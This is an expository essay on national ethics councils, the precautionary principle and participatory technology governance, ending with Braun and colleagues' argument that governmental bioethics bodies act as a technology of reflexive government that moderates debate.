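# Ethics councils, precaution and the "reflexive government" of technology

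## What ethics councils are, and what "reflexive" means

An ethics council is a permanent or temporary body that advises a government or the public on the ethics of science and technology. Its members hear evidence, debate, and publish opinions on matters such as embryo research, cloning, organ transplantation and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Councils usually have no power to permit or forbid anything. The United States set up the first national council in 1974, and most rich countries have since had one.

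Governments tend to appoint an ethics council when a technology has alarmed people. The council questions the technology and recommends some limits, and people may then be readier to accept it. The philosopher Mary Warnock, who chaired a British inquiry into test-tube fertilisation and embryo research in the early 1980s, was open about this. In *Moral Thinking and Government Policy*, Warnock (1985) recalled that nearly everyone wanted a law. The public wanted to be sure that nothing horrible was going on in laboratories, and the scientists wanted to get on with their work without private prosecutions or disruption. The inquiry proposed that research on an embryo should stop fourteen days after fertilisation, shortly before the first trace of an individual body appears. Its members conceded that there is no single biological stage at which research has to stop. They still fixed a day because,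 in the words of the Department of Health & Social Security's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984), "some precise decision must be taken, in order to allay public anxiety".

In the United States, the main Protestant, Jewish and Catholic organisations pressed the White House in 1980 about the dangers of human genetic engineering, and a presidential commission took up the subject. Capron, who took part in the commission's work, writes in *Building the Next Bioethics Commission* (2017) that its report calmed the more frenzied worriers and shielded the field from draconian rules, which he counts as a success.

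People sometimes calm down because somebody has dealt with the cause of their fear, and the fourteen-day limit may well have worked this way. It was a real limit, which Warnock's committee wanted backed by criminal law, perhaps with prison sentences. But a council could also calm people without changing much about the technology, and it is hard to tell from outside which has happened.

### What a council does and who sits on it

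The French national committee, the Comité consultatif national d'éthique, is a typical standing council. CCNE (2022) describes it as a consultative body with "no decision-making power". It publishes opinions on questions sent by the president, ministers and major institutions, or on questions it chooses itself. Since 2011 it has also organised public debates before parliament revises the country's bioethics law, and a 2021 law put it in charge of a yearly public debate on innovation.

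The Ethics Council Act (German Ethics Council, 2007, English translation) lists informing the public and encouraging discussion as the German Ethics Council's first duties, followed by making recommendations for legislators. The council has twenty-six members from science, medicine, theology, philosophy, law and other fields. The Bundestag, the federal parliament, proposes half of them and the government proposes the other half. The Act requires "a pluralist spectrum of opinion". Members serve four-year terms, renewable once, and may not sit in a federal or regional parliament or government. Meetings are public unless the council decides to close them, and members who disagree with an opinion may have their dissent printed in it.

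The best figures on councils in general come from *A survey of national ethics and bioethics committees* (2020), for which Köhler, Reis and Saxena wrote to 146 national committees in early 2018 and received 87 replies. The median committee had fifteen members, six of them women. Nearly all had somebody from medicine (85 of 87), and most had an academic philosopher or ethicist (72) and a lawyer (67). The government appointed the members of 61 committees. Just over half of the committees decided by consensus alone, and a third held public consultations. The median committee produced only two publications a year, and 21 of the 87 made no recommendation to their government in 2017. Only 35 expressed no concern about their own independence. The figures are self-reported, and the averages describe a mixed population because some of the committees mainly approve research projects.

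People have long disagreed about whether council members should be experts in ethics. The philosophers Peter Singer and Deane Wells thought they should, because people trained in moral reasoning would avoid the wishy-washy conclusions such committees usually reach. Warnock answered that there are no moral experts. In her view, the only point of calling people experts is to have others accept their conclusions without question, and nobody gives up a belief about birth or death that way. Her own committee of sixteen had six doctors, a specialist in mammalian development, a professor of theology, lawyers and social workers. They did not all agree, and their report ends with three formal dissents. *Ethics-policy advisory ecosystems* (Pykett, Antanavičiūte and colleagues, 2026) draws a related distinction between "ethics advice" and "ethical advice", because an adviser can know a good deal about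 how moral arguments work without having found the one right thing to do.

### How a council differs from a research ethics committee and a regulator

Warnock's report involves all three kinds of body. Under its scheme, a scientist who wants to study human embryos first asks the ethics committee of the university or hospital where the work will take place for approval. This is a research ethics committee (in the United States, an institutional review board), which approves or rejects individual projects.

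Its approval was to be necessary but not sufficient. The scientist would then apply to a national licensing authority, stating how many embryos the project needed, where they would come from and why no alternative would work. The authority could refuse the application, and it could send inspectors. Such an authority is a regulator, and Britain later got one, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which the HFEA's *Regulating fertility treatment* dates to 1991. It licenses and inspects clinics, and it can suspend or revoke a licence, according to the HFEA's *What we do*.

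Warnock's committee was itself the ethics council. "We did not dictate, we advised," as Warnock put it. The committee told ministers what sort of scheme to have and what the scheme should forbid. Its work ended there, and it never saw an application.

In practice these roles overlap. The report wanted the licensing authority to advise ministers too, and in many poorer countries a single committee does everything. For doubtful cases, Pykett and colleagues suggest asking whether a body applies moral rules that a profession has already settled, as research and clinical ethics bodies do, or has to work out what the rules should be, as government advisers often do.

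### A short history, 1974 to 2019

Ethics councils in the United States began with a scandal. In 1972 a whistleblower revealed that the US Public Health Service had for forty years observed untreated syphilis in poor Black men in Alabama. Congress responded in 1974 with the National Research Act, which created a national commission to protect people who take part in medical and behavioural research. The commission sat until 1978 and is best known for the Belmont Report, whose principles became the basis for federal rules on research on people, as Briggle and Mitcham recount in *Bioethics Committees and Commissions*. No permanent council followed, as successive presidents and Congresses created new ones and let them lapse. In the late 1980s a dispute over abortion froze one council's budget before it had produced a report. President Obama's commission held its last meeting in August 2016.

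In Europe, test-tube fertilisation prompted the creation of ethics councils. The first child conceived that way was born in Britain in July 1978. The British government appointed Warnock's committee in July 1982 and published its report on 18 July 1984, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 18 July 1984 vol 64 cc203-4W* (1984).

France's first IVF baby was born in 1982, and the national ethics committee (CCNE) was created in 1983. The French medical research institute INSERM had already had an ethics committee since 1974, but Sicard notes that it consisted entirely of physicians and researchers. The CCNE was meant to be different because, according to its *Aims*, the questions should not be left to scientists and doctors alone. It now has 45 members besides its president, including lawyers, philosophers and people from the main religious and philosophical traditions, as Le Quotidien du Médecin reported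 in *Le CCNE quadra ambitieux*.

Germany's council came later, when Chancellor Gerhard Schröder formed a National Ethics Council in 2001. Opposition politicians objected that ethics advice belonged with parliament, not in the chancellor's office, as Stafford reported in *German ethics council under fire*. The Act of 2007 largely addressed this objection with its even split of nominations. The present German Ethics Council says it was constituted on 11 April 2008.

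*Taking stock of the availability and functions of National Ethics Committees worldwide* (Hummel, Adam and colleagues, 2021) lists 124 national committees in 100 countries as of late 2019. Other writers often repeat that number, but perhaps only half of the committees were ethics councils proper. Forty-one mainly review research projects, and another twelve write policy for research. Only 50 are general bioethics councils, though some of the sixteen with mixed duties do the same work. The list also includes bodies that had closed since 2010 and at least one, Britain's Nuffield Council, that no government runs. Committees in high-income countries wrote 88 per cent of the 1,108 opinions that Hummel and colleagues collected.

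### Two meanings of "reflexive"

Much of the theory about these councils turns on the word "reflexive", and writers use it for quite different things.

In ordinary academic usage, being reflexive means examining one's own assumptions. The German sociologist Ulrich Beck gives an example of experts failing to do this. In 1985 a council of environmental experts reported that the population's exposure to lead was "not dangerous on average". Beck (1986), in *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution*, the first chapter of *Risk Society*, criticised the use of an average. If two men have two apples and one of them eats both, they have eaten one each on average. Asking about the average already disregards the people whose work, food or neighbourhood exposes them to far more lead than others. Experts who asked why they were reporting an average, and whom it hid, would be reflexive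 in this sense.

Beck uses the word differently. In the same chapter, he writes, "Modernization is becoming reflexive; it is becoming its own theme." He is describing what happens to industrial societies, whether or not the people in them are thoughtful. Medieval streets stank because cities had too little sanitary technology, whereas modern hazards such as radioactivity, pesticides in food and the death of forests in countries that hardly pollute come from having a great deal of industry. People cannot see or smell most of these hazards. They cross borders and may outlast generations, and private insurers will not cover a nuclear plant. Such a society used to argue mainly about how to share the proceeds of production, but it spends more and more of its politics on managing the side effects.

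Beck later argued more sharply, in *Critical Theory of World Risk Society*, that these threats result from the successes of modernization, not its errors. He also distinguished two ideas that readers confuse. At first, a society confronts itself without reflection, in something closer to a reflex. Modernization becomes "reflexive" in a narrower sense only when conflict makes people notice that the institutions meant to control the risks also helped produce them. A society can remain at the first stage for a long time.

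Beck's theory fits the European ethics councils fairly well. Test-tube fertilisation alarmed people because it worked, and Warnock's report describes a sense that events were moving too fast for anyone to take in their implications. The theory fits the American commission less well, since that commission arose from plain wrongdoing. It is also something of a stretch to call embryo research a "risk", because it poisoned nobody and the unease was moral, though Beck did later add the decoding of the human genome to the list. A harsher objection, made in the encyclopedia entry *reflexive modernization*, is that the theory is too abstract to test even in principle. That seems right about the theory as a whole. Beck gives a plausible reason why governments might have wanted councils when they did, but the councils' existence is not evidence for the theory.

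### Government as the shaping of conduct

The other borrowed idea comes from the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who in lectures of the late 1970s used "government" broadly, to mean any deliberate attempt to guide how people behave. He called this "the conduct of conduct", a pun on the verb, meaning to lead, and the noun, meaning how a person behaves. Ministries govern in this sense, but so do doctors, teachers and employers, and people also govern themselves. Lait (2010) discusses the phrase in *Mitchell Dean, Governmentality*, a review of the standard textbook on the subject.

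A technology of government is a practical device for shaping people's conduct. One example is the food diary, a sheet with a column for each meal, which a clinic gives to a patient who wants to lose weight. The clinic doesn't forbid anything, but a patient who has to write down every biscuit starts to notice biscuits and eat fewer of them, and after a month or so may see eating as something to record and account for. The diary changes the patient's conduct by changing what the patient pays attention to. It can also fail, because patients forget and some lie. Lait stresses this side of Foucault's idea, that programmes of government often miss their aim and that a description of a programme is not evidence of its effect.

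The idea draws attention to a kind of influence that is easy to miss when people ask only whether anyone has to obey a council. It doesn't imply that this influence is harmful, and the food diary may be good for the patient. A council with no power to decide can still do much to shape how a country argues: which questions come up and in what order, who counts as a reasonable person to ask, and what tone is fitting. The French and German laws give their councils a public task of this kind, and a 2005 UNESCO declaration, which Köhler and colleagues reprint in part, asks ethics committees everywhere to foster debate and education.

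Advocates of precaution and of humility in governing technology hold that governments should act against serious harm before the science is certain, and should be open about what they do not know. The political scientists and sociologists Kathrin Braun, Svea Luise Herrmann, Sabine Könninger and Alfred Moore argued in 2010 that ethics councils teach a society to talk about technology in a moderate way while doing little to change how the technology develops, a case of what the sociologist Mitchell Dean calls reflexive government. Defenders of the councils see them as a way for people who disagree about morals to reason together in public and still arrive at a law. Other critics ask which scientists, companies or ministers get what they want when a council gives its opinion.

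## The case for precaution and humility in governing technology

Reformers who wanted governments to handle technology differently complained that scientists often proved a product harmful only after people had been using it for years. *Towards Innovation Democracy?* (2014), by the science policy researcher Andy Stirling, lists asbestos, benzene, thalidomide, lead in petrol and the chlorofluorocarbons that damaged the ozone layer among the cases where late recognition hurt people or the environment and cost the industries concerned a great deal of money. The list leaves out false alarms, so it can't show how often early warnings are right, but it does show that waiting for proof can be harmful and expensive. The precautionary principle is the best-known attempt to make governments take those consequences into account.

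### The principle in law

The German name for the precautionary principle, *Vorsorgeprinzip*, comes from a word for making provision in advance. *Precautionary principle* (2021), published by Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, distinguishes precaution from the more familiar duties of repair and prevention. The state can only repair damage that has already happened, and it has to prevent damage that is reasonably likely. Precaution also lets the state act when nobody yet knows how probable the damage is, how large it would be or what exactly would cause it. The federal government made precaution a guiding principle of its environmental policy in a 1976 report and again in guidelines of 1986.

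In German law, the precautionary principle mainly changes the evidence the state needs to act. Officials can act on what the Umweltbundesamt calls "plausible or serious indications" of a risk, without being convinced that the risk is real. Whoever is causing the concern then has to refute those indications. The state's response can range from collecting more information to banning a substance.

In 1992, governments at a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro adopted a more guarded wording as Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration. Where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, states are not to use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. They are to apply this principle according to their capabilities.

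The fullest official guide to using the principle is the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000). The Commission wanted governments to share one understanding of precaution and to stop using it as a cover for keeping out foreign goods. Under its guidelines, officials identify a possible harm, then obtain as complete a scientific evaluation as they can, with the degree of uncertainty stated at each stage. If the evaluation cannot settle how big the risk is, politicians decide whether society should accept it. They may ban the product, fund research, warn the public or do nothing.

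Policymakers must choose measures that are proportionate to the protection they want and consistent with those they already use in comparable areas where the science is complete. They must compare the costs and benefits of acting with those of not acting, and revisit the measures as evidence comes in. They should also hear dissenting scientists, even if they are a minority, as long as they are credible. Although the Commission relies heavily on scientific committees, it says explicitly that the decision whether to act is political.

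The European Court of Justice had already applied this reasoning in 1998, when it upheld the Commission's ban on exports of British beef. The Commission had imposed the ban to limit the spread of BSE, or "mad cow disease", when scientists could not say how dangerous the meat was to people. The court held that where the existence or extent of a health risk is uncertain, the institutions may protect people without waiting for the risk to become fully apparent.

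### Weak and strong versions

Commentators usually divide versions of the principle into weak and strong. Under a weak version, such as Principle 15, a government can still refuse to act because a measure costs too much or the damage would be slight, but not merely because the science is incomplete. A strong version requires governments to restrict any activity that might cause serious harm until somebody shows that it is safe.

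Actual precautionary rules are often hard to classify as moderate or extreme. The European Commission records that in 1990, ministers from the North Sea countries promised to act against certain pollutants even without scientific proof that the emissions were doing any damage. The promise was less extreme than it sounds, because it covered only substances that were persistent, toxic and liable to build up in living things. Those properties already gave the ministers good reason to worry.

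European law applies a strong version of the precautionary principle to a few kinds of product. Legislators treat medicines, pesticides and food additives as hazardous until their makers show otherwise. For most other goods, consumers and their associations have to demonstrate the danger, according to *The precautionary principle*, a summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Officials may shift the burden of proof to the producer in a particular case, but the European Commission refused to make that a general rule.

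### Release now, or wait?

A small calculation shows why a modest chance of disaster can justify delay. Suppose a new technology brings 100 in benefit if it is safe and does 10,000 in harm if it is dangerous. A government can release it now, never release it, or wait for a test that reveals for certain whether it is dangerous. Waiting reduces the benefit of a safe technology to 90. If the test shows that the technology is dangerous, the government does not release it, and the result is 0.

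Let *p* be the chance that the technology is dangerous. The expected value of an option is the sum of its possible results, each multiplied by its chance:

- release now: 100 × (1 − *p*) − 10,000 × *p*, or 100 − 10,100*p*
- wait for the test: 90 × (1 − *p*), or 90 − 90*p*
- never release: 0

Releasing now is better than never releasing if 100 is more than 10,100*p*, so *p* has to be below 1 in 101, or about 1 per cent. Releasing now is better than waiting only if 100 − 10,100*p* is more than 90 − 90*p*, which requires *p* to be below 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1 per cent.

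| Chance of danger | Release now | Wait for the test | Never release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 95.0 | 90.0 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 49.5 | 89.6 | 0 |
| 2% | −102.0 | 88.2 | 0 |

The middle row matters most for policy. At a 0.5 per cent chance of danger, releasing the technology is better than giving it up for good, but waiting is worth almost twice as much as releasing it. People who consider only whether to release a technology or give it up can easily miss this.

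Some of the numbers affect the result more than others. A perfect test is unrealistic, but one that catches only half of the dangerous cases, and never fails a safe one, raises the second threshold only to about 0.2 per cent. The share of the benefit lost by waiting matters more. If it is half instead of a tenth, releasing now is the best choice up to about a 0.5 per cent chance of danger. The possibility of recall matters most. If the government could withdraw a dangerous technology after a tenth of the damage, for a loss of 1,000, it should release the technology at once unless the chance of danger is above about 1 per cent.

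This last result is the main argument for giving irreversible harm special weight. A government that holds back a technology can still release it next year, but it may be unable to recall one that spreads or persists. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, as when a patient dies before a treatment arrives.

The calculation is also hard to apply. Waiting becomes the better choice when the chance that the technology is dangerous exceeds about one in a thousand, but there is only one such technology, so nobody can estimate that chance by counting how often it turns out to be dangerous. A company may truthfully report that it has found no evidence of danger when the chance could still be 0.05 per cent, below the threshold, or 0.5 per cent, above it.

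### The objection that strong precaution forbids everything

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to the precautionary principle, most fully in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Sunstein largely accepts weak versions of the principle, which he thinks are true and rather obvious. He argues that the strong version offers no guidance because there are risks on every side, so applying it consistently would forbid both acting and not acting. If a government may not permit anything that could do serious harm, it may not approve a new drug, which could injure people. It may not withhold the drug either, because people could die without it.

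A strong precautionary rule is awkward to apply to the first trials of new drugs in people. In 2006, six healthy men in London suffered multiple organ failure after taking an experimental antibody called TGN1412 in one such trial. The rule would have stopped that trial, but it would also have stopped many others, because no company can prove a drug safe in people before anyone has taken it. Patients would then have gone without medicines they now rely on.

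Sunstein argues that the principle nevertheless seems to provide guidance because people apply it to whatever has frightened them. They notice a new or vivid risk, such as a genetically modified crop, and overlook familiar ones, such as the pesticides or poor harvests that the crop might have reduced.

The objection succeeds against the strong version as a general rule. The table above assumed that never releasing the technology would do no harm, and so scored it 0. If going without the technology might also lead to a loss of 10,000, a rule against risking 10,000 gives no basis for choosing between the options. Stirling, a leading defender of precaution, acknowledges that deciding not to innovate brings its own pros, cons and uncertainties.

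The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replied in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) by specifying when the principle applies. He adapted John Rawls's conditions for when it is reasonable to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome. Gardiner argued that decision-makers should do so if they lack reliable probabilities, they care little about gaining more than the cautious option guarantees, and the other options could have unacceptable outcomes. He added that the feared outcome must be realistic.

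Suppose that in the release-or-wait case the government has no figure for *p*, and that the possible loss of 10,000 from releasing now is unacceptable. The worst result of waiting is 0, and a government that waits gives up only 10 if the technology is safe. If there is also a credible account of how the harm could happen, Gardiner's conditions are close enough to being met, and the government should wait. They are not met for a drug that dying patients need, because those patients care very much about the gains. The principle then doesn't apply, and people have to argue the case on other grounds.

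Without a requirement that threats be realistic, people could halt any technology by imagining a catastrophe it might cause. *The Idea of Precaution*, a paper on the regulation of new biotechnologies, examines the thesis that people have a duty to prevent possible damage, or keep it within permissible limits, even if they know only that its probability is greater than zero. But nearly every catastrophe people can describe has a probability greater than zero.

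Gardiner's version avoids Sunstein's objection, but it covers fewer cases than campaigners for precaution would like, because in most disputes about technology at least one side cares a great deal about the benefits.

### Precaution as a wider inquiry

Sunstein and Gardiner both treat precaution as a rule for choosing among options, but other writers think this misdescribes it. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* points out that precautionary policies have rarely contained definite decision rules. It suggests thinking of precaution as a way of deliberating in which people state their starting values openly, including their views on who should have to prove what. *Precautionary Principle in Adjudicating Uncertainties*, a review of science and law, also treats precaution as setting up procedures rather than prescribing a result.

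Stirling (2012), in *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience*, distinguishes four conditions people may face when they assess a technology. They face "risk" when they are confident about both the possible outcomes and the probabilities, and "uncertainty" when they know the outcomes but have no firm basis for the probabilities. They face "ambiguity" when they disagree about what the outcomes are or which of them count as harm, and "ignorance" when they do not know what might happen at all.

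The release-or-wait table assumes risk in this sense. Under uncertainty, nobody can fill in the first column. Under ambiguity, people disagree about the 100 and the 10,000. Stirling's example is genetically modified food, where some people worry about human health and others about small farmers' livelihoods, indigenous food cultures or a few companies' control of seeds. They could all accept the same toxicology report and still disagree. Under ignorance, the table omits an outcome nobody has thought of. When manufacturers first put chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators, hardly anyone was thinking about damage to the ozone layer.

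Stirling objects that regulators treat all four conditions as risk because risk is the one they can calculate. In the cases of the ozone layer, BSE and hormone-disrupting chemicals, he says, people outside formal risk assessment noticed the early warnings first. He wants to "broaden out" the appraisal to include more options, disciplines and kinds of people. Regulators routinely ask whether a product is worse than the worst practice now on the market. They might get a very different answer if they also asked whether anyone needs the product, or how to meet the same need most safely.

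Lock-in makes this more urgent, because once a society has chosen a technology, it builds skills, investments and habits around it, and the alternatives wither. Stirling gives the examples of the QWERTY keyboard, the light-water nuclear reactor and the city built around the car. He therefore objects to treating innovation as a race along one track, where the only question is speed, and argues that people should also be able to ask which direction to take and who chose it.

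Stirling (2008), in *"Opening up" and "closing down"*, distinguishes two ways an inquiry can end. It closes a choice down when it gives politicians a single recommendation that they can present as the answer, and opens the choice up when it sets out several defensible courses with the values and assumptions that support each. Either can happen whether experts or citizens take part, and Stirling warns that public engagement designed to reach a consensus can shut out dissent as effectively as a narrow risk assessment. The warning is relevant to ethics councils because more than half of the national committees in the 2018 survey decided by consensus alone.

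Sunstein's objection has little force against precaution of this kind, which doesn't forbid anything. The framework Stirling (2016) proposes also keeps ordinary risk assessment for the conditions where it works. The weakness of this approach is that broadening an inquiry provides no rule for when to end it, although Stirling says that decisions will still be made and will be more openly political. Each further round of inquiry adds delay, as waiting does in the example. A government could also listen to every perspective, publish a careful map of the alternatives, and then do what it had always intended.

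Openness does not necessarily favour caution either. In 1998 the American senator Richard Shelby inserted into a spending bill a requirement that publicly funded research data be open to the public. His immediate aim was to obtain the data behind a Harvard study of fine particles in the air, which supported a strict new pollution standard. Jasanoff (2003) tells this story in *Technologies of Humility* to warn people who expect openness to calm disputes. Research has repeatedly found, she writes, that transparency can make disputes worse, because each side uses what it learns to find flaws in the other's position.

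### Jasanoff's four questions

Sheila Jasanoff, who teaches science and technology studies at Harvard, nevertheless favours participation. She criticises what this literature sometimes calls the technical model, in which experts measure a technology's risks and present the result as free of values. She calls its instruments, such as risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis, "technologies of hubris". They make the known look like everything there is to know, and they exclude people who can't put their objections in the experts' terms. When something goes wrong, the experts tend to learn only what fits their original assumptions. After a methyl isocyanate leak from a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the chemical industry improved its accounting and its communication about risk. But according to Jasanoff, no one developed a method for assessing what happens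 when a company moves a hazardous process to a very different industrial culture.

She proposes to complement these methods with "technologies of humility", by which she means habits of inquiry that institutions adopt. She organises them around four questions.

How people frame a problem limits the solutions they can find. Toxicologists have become very good at testing chemicals one at a time, but people are exposed to many at once. If testing policy covers only single chemicals, better tests will not show what the mixture does. Jasanoff wants governments to have a regular process for revisiting the original framing of a problem with the public's help, and observes that few have one.

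Risk assessors usually judge who is vulnerable by grouping people according to physical traits, such as age or genetic predisposition. These groups leave out much of what decides whether someone copes with a disaster, including where they live, what has happened there before and who is around to help. Jasanoff thinks people should take part in analysing their own vulnerability because they know these things.

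In the release-or-wait example, the 100 and the 10,000 may fall on different people, and adding them up hides who benefits. In 1998 an American cotton-seed company patented a way of making crops produce sterile seed, which would stop farmers saving seed for the next year. When rumours spread that Monsanto would buy the company, a small campaigning organisation named the technique "Terminator" and started a worldwide campaign on behalf of poor farmers. Monsanto backed down while the technology was still years from the market. In Jasanoff's view, the campaigners carried out the assessment that official bodies had failed to provide.

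Learning from a failure is difficult when people disagree about why it happened. Those in charge may see a different cause from those who suffered. Jasanoff doubts that there is always one correct lesson that an institution could learn if it were willing. She would have societies compare the rival explanations in public.

When she discusses distribution, Jasanoff criticises ethics councils as they stood in 2003. She writes that they are frequently "end-of-pipe" devices, which reassure the public that somebody has thought about values, but only after the important choices have been made. She adds that "ethics" is too narrow a word for the economic upheavals that a new technology can bring. Braun and colleagues later argued that the councils already had many of the features that reformers like Jasanoff wanted, and that these features had drawbacks.

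### Responsible innovation, and what the reformers expected

Jasanoff doesn't say what a government should do when the answers to her questions are bad. Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten partly filled this gap in *Developing a Framework for Responsible Innovation* (2013), drawing on their work with British research funders. They named four dimensions of responsible innovation. Anticipation means asking "what if?" systematically and early, while researchers can still change course. Reflexivity means that scientists and funders examine their own assumptions. This is the ordinary academic sense of the word, not Beck's. Inclusion brings in people beyond the usual experts and interest groups. Responsiveness is the ability to change the direction of the work based on what the other three reveal.

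Their main case was a British project on cooling the planet. The researchers planned to fly a balloon on a hose about a kilometre long and spray a little water from it, to test equipment that might one day carry reflective particles into the stratosphere. Although the water was harmless, the research councils funding the project required it to pass a review before the flight, and Macnaghten chaired the panel. In 2011 the panel was satisfied about safety but wanted the team to think more about where the research might lead and listen more to the public. The funders postponed the flight. The team called it off the following year, partly because some of those involved had applied for a patent on the technology.

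This case suggests that responsiveness can affect a project when the people who ask the questions also influence its funding. But it is only one case, and in some respects an easy one, because the test was small, no company stood to lose a product, and the patent dispute might have ended the test anyway.

Jasanoff wanted citizens, scientists, companies and officials to engage with one another from the early stages of research, and expected discussion of her four questions to produce "richer deliberation" rather than just harden positions. She also wanted this engagement to reach inside companies, because governments' experiments in participation had left out product design. Stirling expected regulators to hear warnings sooner, and politicians to defend their decisions as choices rather than claim that the science had left them no alternative.

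Advocates of precaution and humility have much better evidence that the old methods failed than that the new ones would work. The disasters had happened, while the institutions that might have prevented them were mostly still proposals. Jasanoff called her four questions "pebbles thrown into a pond" and conceded that they might be too weak to change institutions in any serious way.

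## The claim that ethics councils are a technology of reflexive government

Jasanoff wanted institutions that would bring in lay people, discuss values openly and admit what they did not know. When she published her four questions in 2003, Germany, France and Britain already had ethics councils that did some of this. In *Ethical Reflection Must Always be Measured*, Braun, Herrmann and colleagues (2010) asked whether these councils were the technologies of humility she wanted, and answered "yes, but". They argued that the councils had moved well away from the technical model, but in a way that shielded technological development from serious challenge.

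The same four researchers published a companion article that year in *Economy and Society*. The thesis takes its name from the article's subtitle, "Governmental bioethics as a new technology of reflexive government". The article is about what they call the governmental ethics regime, meaning all the ethics councils, commissions and public consultations that a government commissions or sponsors.

Both articles came out of a University of Hanover project that ran from 2004 to 2006, according to *Genealogie der Ethikpolitik* (2016), a history of French ethics policy by Könninger, who had studied France for the project. The researchers read founding documents, reports, position papers and minutes from the early 1980s to 2005, interviewed more than thirty members of ethics bodies in the three countries, and sat in on meetings.

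### Governing a process, or governing how others govern

The sociologist Mitchell Dean distinguishes "the government of processes" from "the government of government". To reduce unemployment, for example, a government can act on the process directly by hiring people, building roads or subsidising a shipyard. If ministers believe that world markets have put jobs beyond their control, they may instead act on the people and offices that deal with unemployment, by setting targets for job centres, making them compete for contracts, and sending the unemployed on courses in how to present themselves to employers. The ministers are then governing how others govern, including how the unemployed govern themselves.

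Dean calls this reflexive government and sees it emerging in the 1980s and 1990s, mostly in economic policy and industrial relations. "Reflexive" here means only that government has become its own object. It does not imply that ministers are examining their assumptions, which is the ordinary academic sense, or that industrial society is confronting its own side effects, which is Beck's.

Reflexive government usually starts from a belief that something is inevitable. In Dean's words, governments mobilise people and institutions "in the face of processes that are deemed beyond governmental control". Braun and colleagues think that many politicians and academics see technology in this way. Whenever a new technique causes a dispute, somebody says "you cannot stop it", or that if we don't do it, someone else will. Once people accept this, there is little point in arguing about whether to have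 the technology. A government can still shape how they argue about living with it, and on this account it uses ethics councils to do this.

The account can cover only part of what governments did. Britain, for example, also licensed fertility clinics through the HFEA, which is a very direct form of government. Braun and colleagues accept that governments may think they can regulate technology to some extent. Their claim is about what ethics bodies add to such regulation.

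### How disputes over technology became "ethical"

Braun and colleagues follow Max Weber in counting as ethical whatever the people involved call ethical. They ask when and why people began to use the word, rather than whether the councils' work is really ethics. This was sensible, because the people they interviewed did not share a definition. A member of the French committee, the CCNE, said that ethics meant making one's own rules for living, and added that few colleagues gave the word much thought. A member of a German parliamentary commission said almost the opposite, that a problem is ethical when it affects society as a whole and individuals cannot settle it alone. At most, the interviewees agreed that ethics differed from the pursuit of profit.

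The historical part of the argument depends on Foucault's idea of problematisation. People problematise a way of governing when they stop taking it for granted and start asking whether it is good enough. Braun and colleagues argue that this happened around 1980 to two ways of governing science, scientists' self-regulation and common morality.

Scientific self-regulation had recently looked like a success. At conferences at Asilomar in California in 1973 and 1975, biologists discussed the dangers of recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. They treated these dangers as risks to health and safety, which made containing them a technical matter and therefore one for scientists to deal with.

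West Germany's research minister admired Asilomar as an example of science regulating itself responsibly. In the country's dispute over nuclear power, opponents also talked about risk, but they used the word politically, to question whether Germany should have the technology at all. The government did not want the same dispute about genetic technology. According to a member of the parliamentary commission on the subject, it wanted people to discuss how to go ahead, not whether to. The research ministry then sponsored an "ethical–philosophical" debate among experts, which Braun and colleagues interpret as a substitute for the public argument about risk.

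The French evidence is more explicit. In 1978 President Giscard d'Estaing commissioned a report on the social consequences of modern biology, which the scientists Gros, Jacob and Royer delivered in 1979. They thought that new techniques might disturb family structure, relations between men and women, and traditional behaviour in reproduction and sexuality. In their view, neither individuals nor scientists should have to handle these problems alone. They recommended a permanent body for reflection and a dialogue between science and society, so that ethical and social problems would not block scientific development.

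An institution's purpose is rarely written down so plainly before the institution exists. But a president from a rival party created the CCNE four years later, and may have had other reasons. Könninger also traces the change in language back to INSERM's committee of 1974, which arose amid arguments about experiments on people. On her account, the doctors and researchers who took part in those arguments were replacing a conservative medical morality, which could have blocked some research, with a language of ethics that secured their freedom to do it.

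In Britain, common morality was the more visible problem. Pro-life organisations insisted that morals and politics belonged together. Warnock replied that "common morality" was a myth, so nobody could simply write it into statute, and that her committee was there to advise on policy, not to judge between moral standpoints. She still saw a role for the law, writing that a society with no limits in this area would be a society without moral scruples. People shared a desire for "some principles or other" to govern the new techniques.

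Braun and colleagues emphasise this phrase, which they think shows that the principles were interchangeable and that it mattered only that there should be some. That reading is strained. People who agree that a road needs a speed limit but disagree about the number still end up with a specific limit and a fine for exceeding it, and Warnock's fourteen-day limit was just as specific.

In all three stories, ministers faced the same dilemma. They wanted to promote research, partly for economic reasons, but they also had to reassure people who thought it threatened the social order. A council gives both sides a place to keep talking while the research continues, but it does not remove the conflict. Braun and colleagues borrow Marx's phrase for such an arrangement, a "modus vivendi".

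### Moderate members and provisional answers

Braun and colleagues found that Britain, France and Germany all balanced the scientists on their councils with other people, though in different ways, whereas the technical model would predict councils of scientists. At least half the members of the main British bodies had to be lay people, defined as those who did not practise medicine or science and did not run, fund or carry out biomedical research. The French committee had to include Catholic, Protestant, Jewish, Muslim and atheist members. Germany had no such rule, and experts in medicine, science and law predominated, but the national council also had members from the Catholic and Protestant churches.

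Few of the non-scientists were professional ethicists. In July 2007 the Human Genetics Commission, which advised the British government, had two trained moral philosophers among its nineteen members. The HFEA, the fertility regulator, also had two out of nineteen, and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics had four out of eighteen. This is slightly at odds with an earlier paper from the same project, Herrmann and Könninger's *… But you Cannot Influence the Direction of your Thinking* (2007), which announced a new professional, the "ethics expert", because it suggests that a member could become one without any training in ethics.

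Many interviewees said that members needed, above all, to be good at moderate discussion. A good member could treat every position as open to debate, put the other side's case without giving offence, and accept a compromise. One British interviewee called this quality "clubbability". The article takes its title from a French interviewee, who said that ethical reflection "must always be measured", because nobody on the committee claimed to have the truth.

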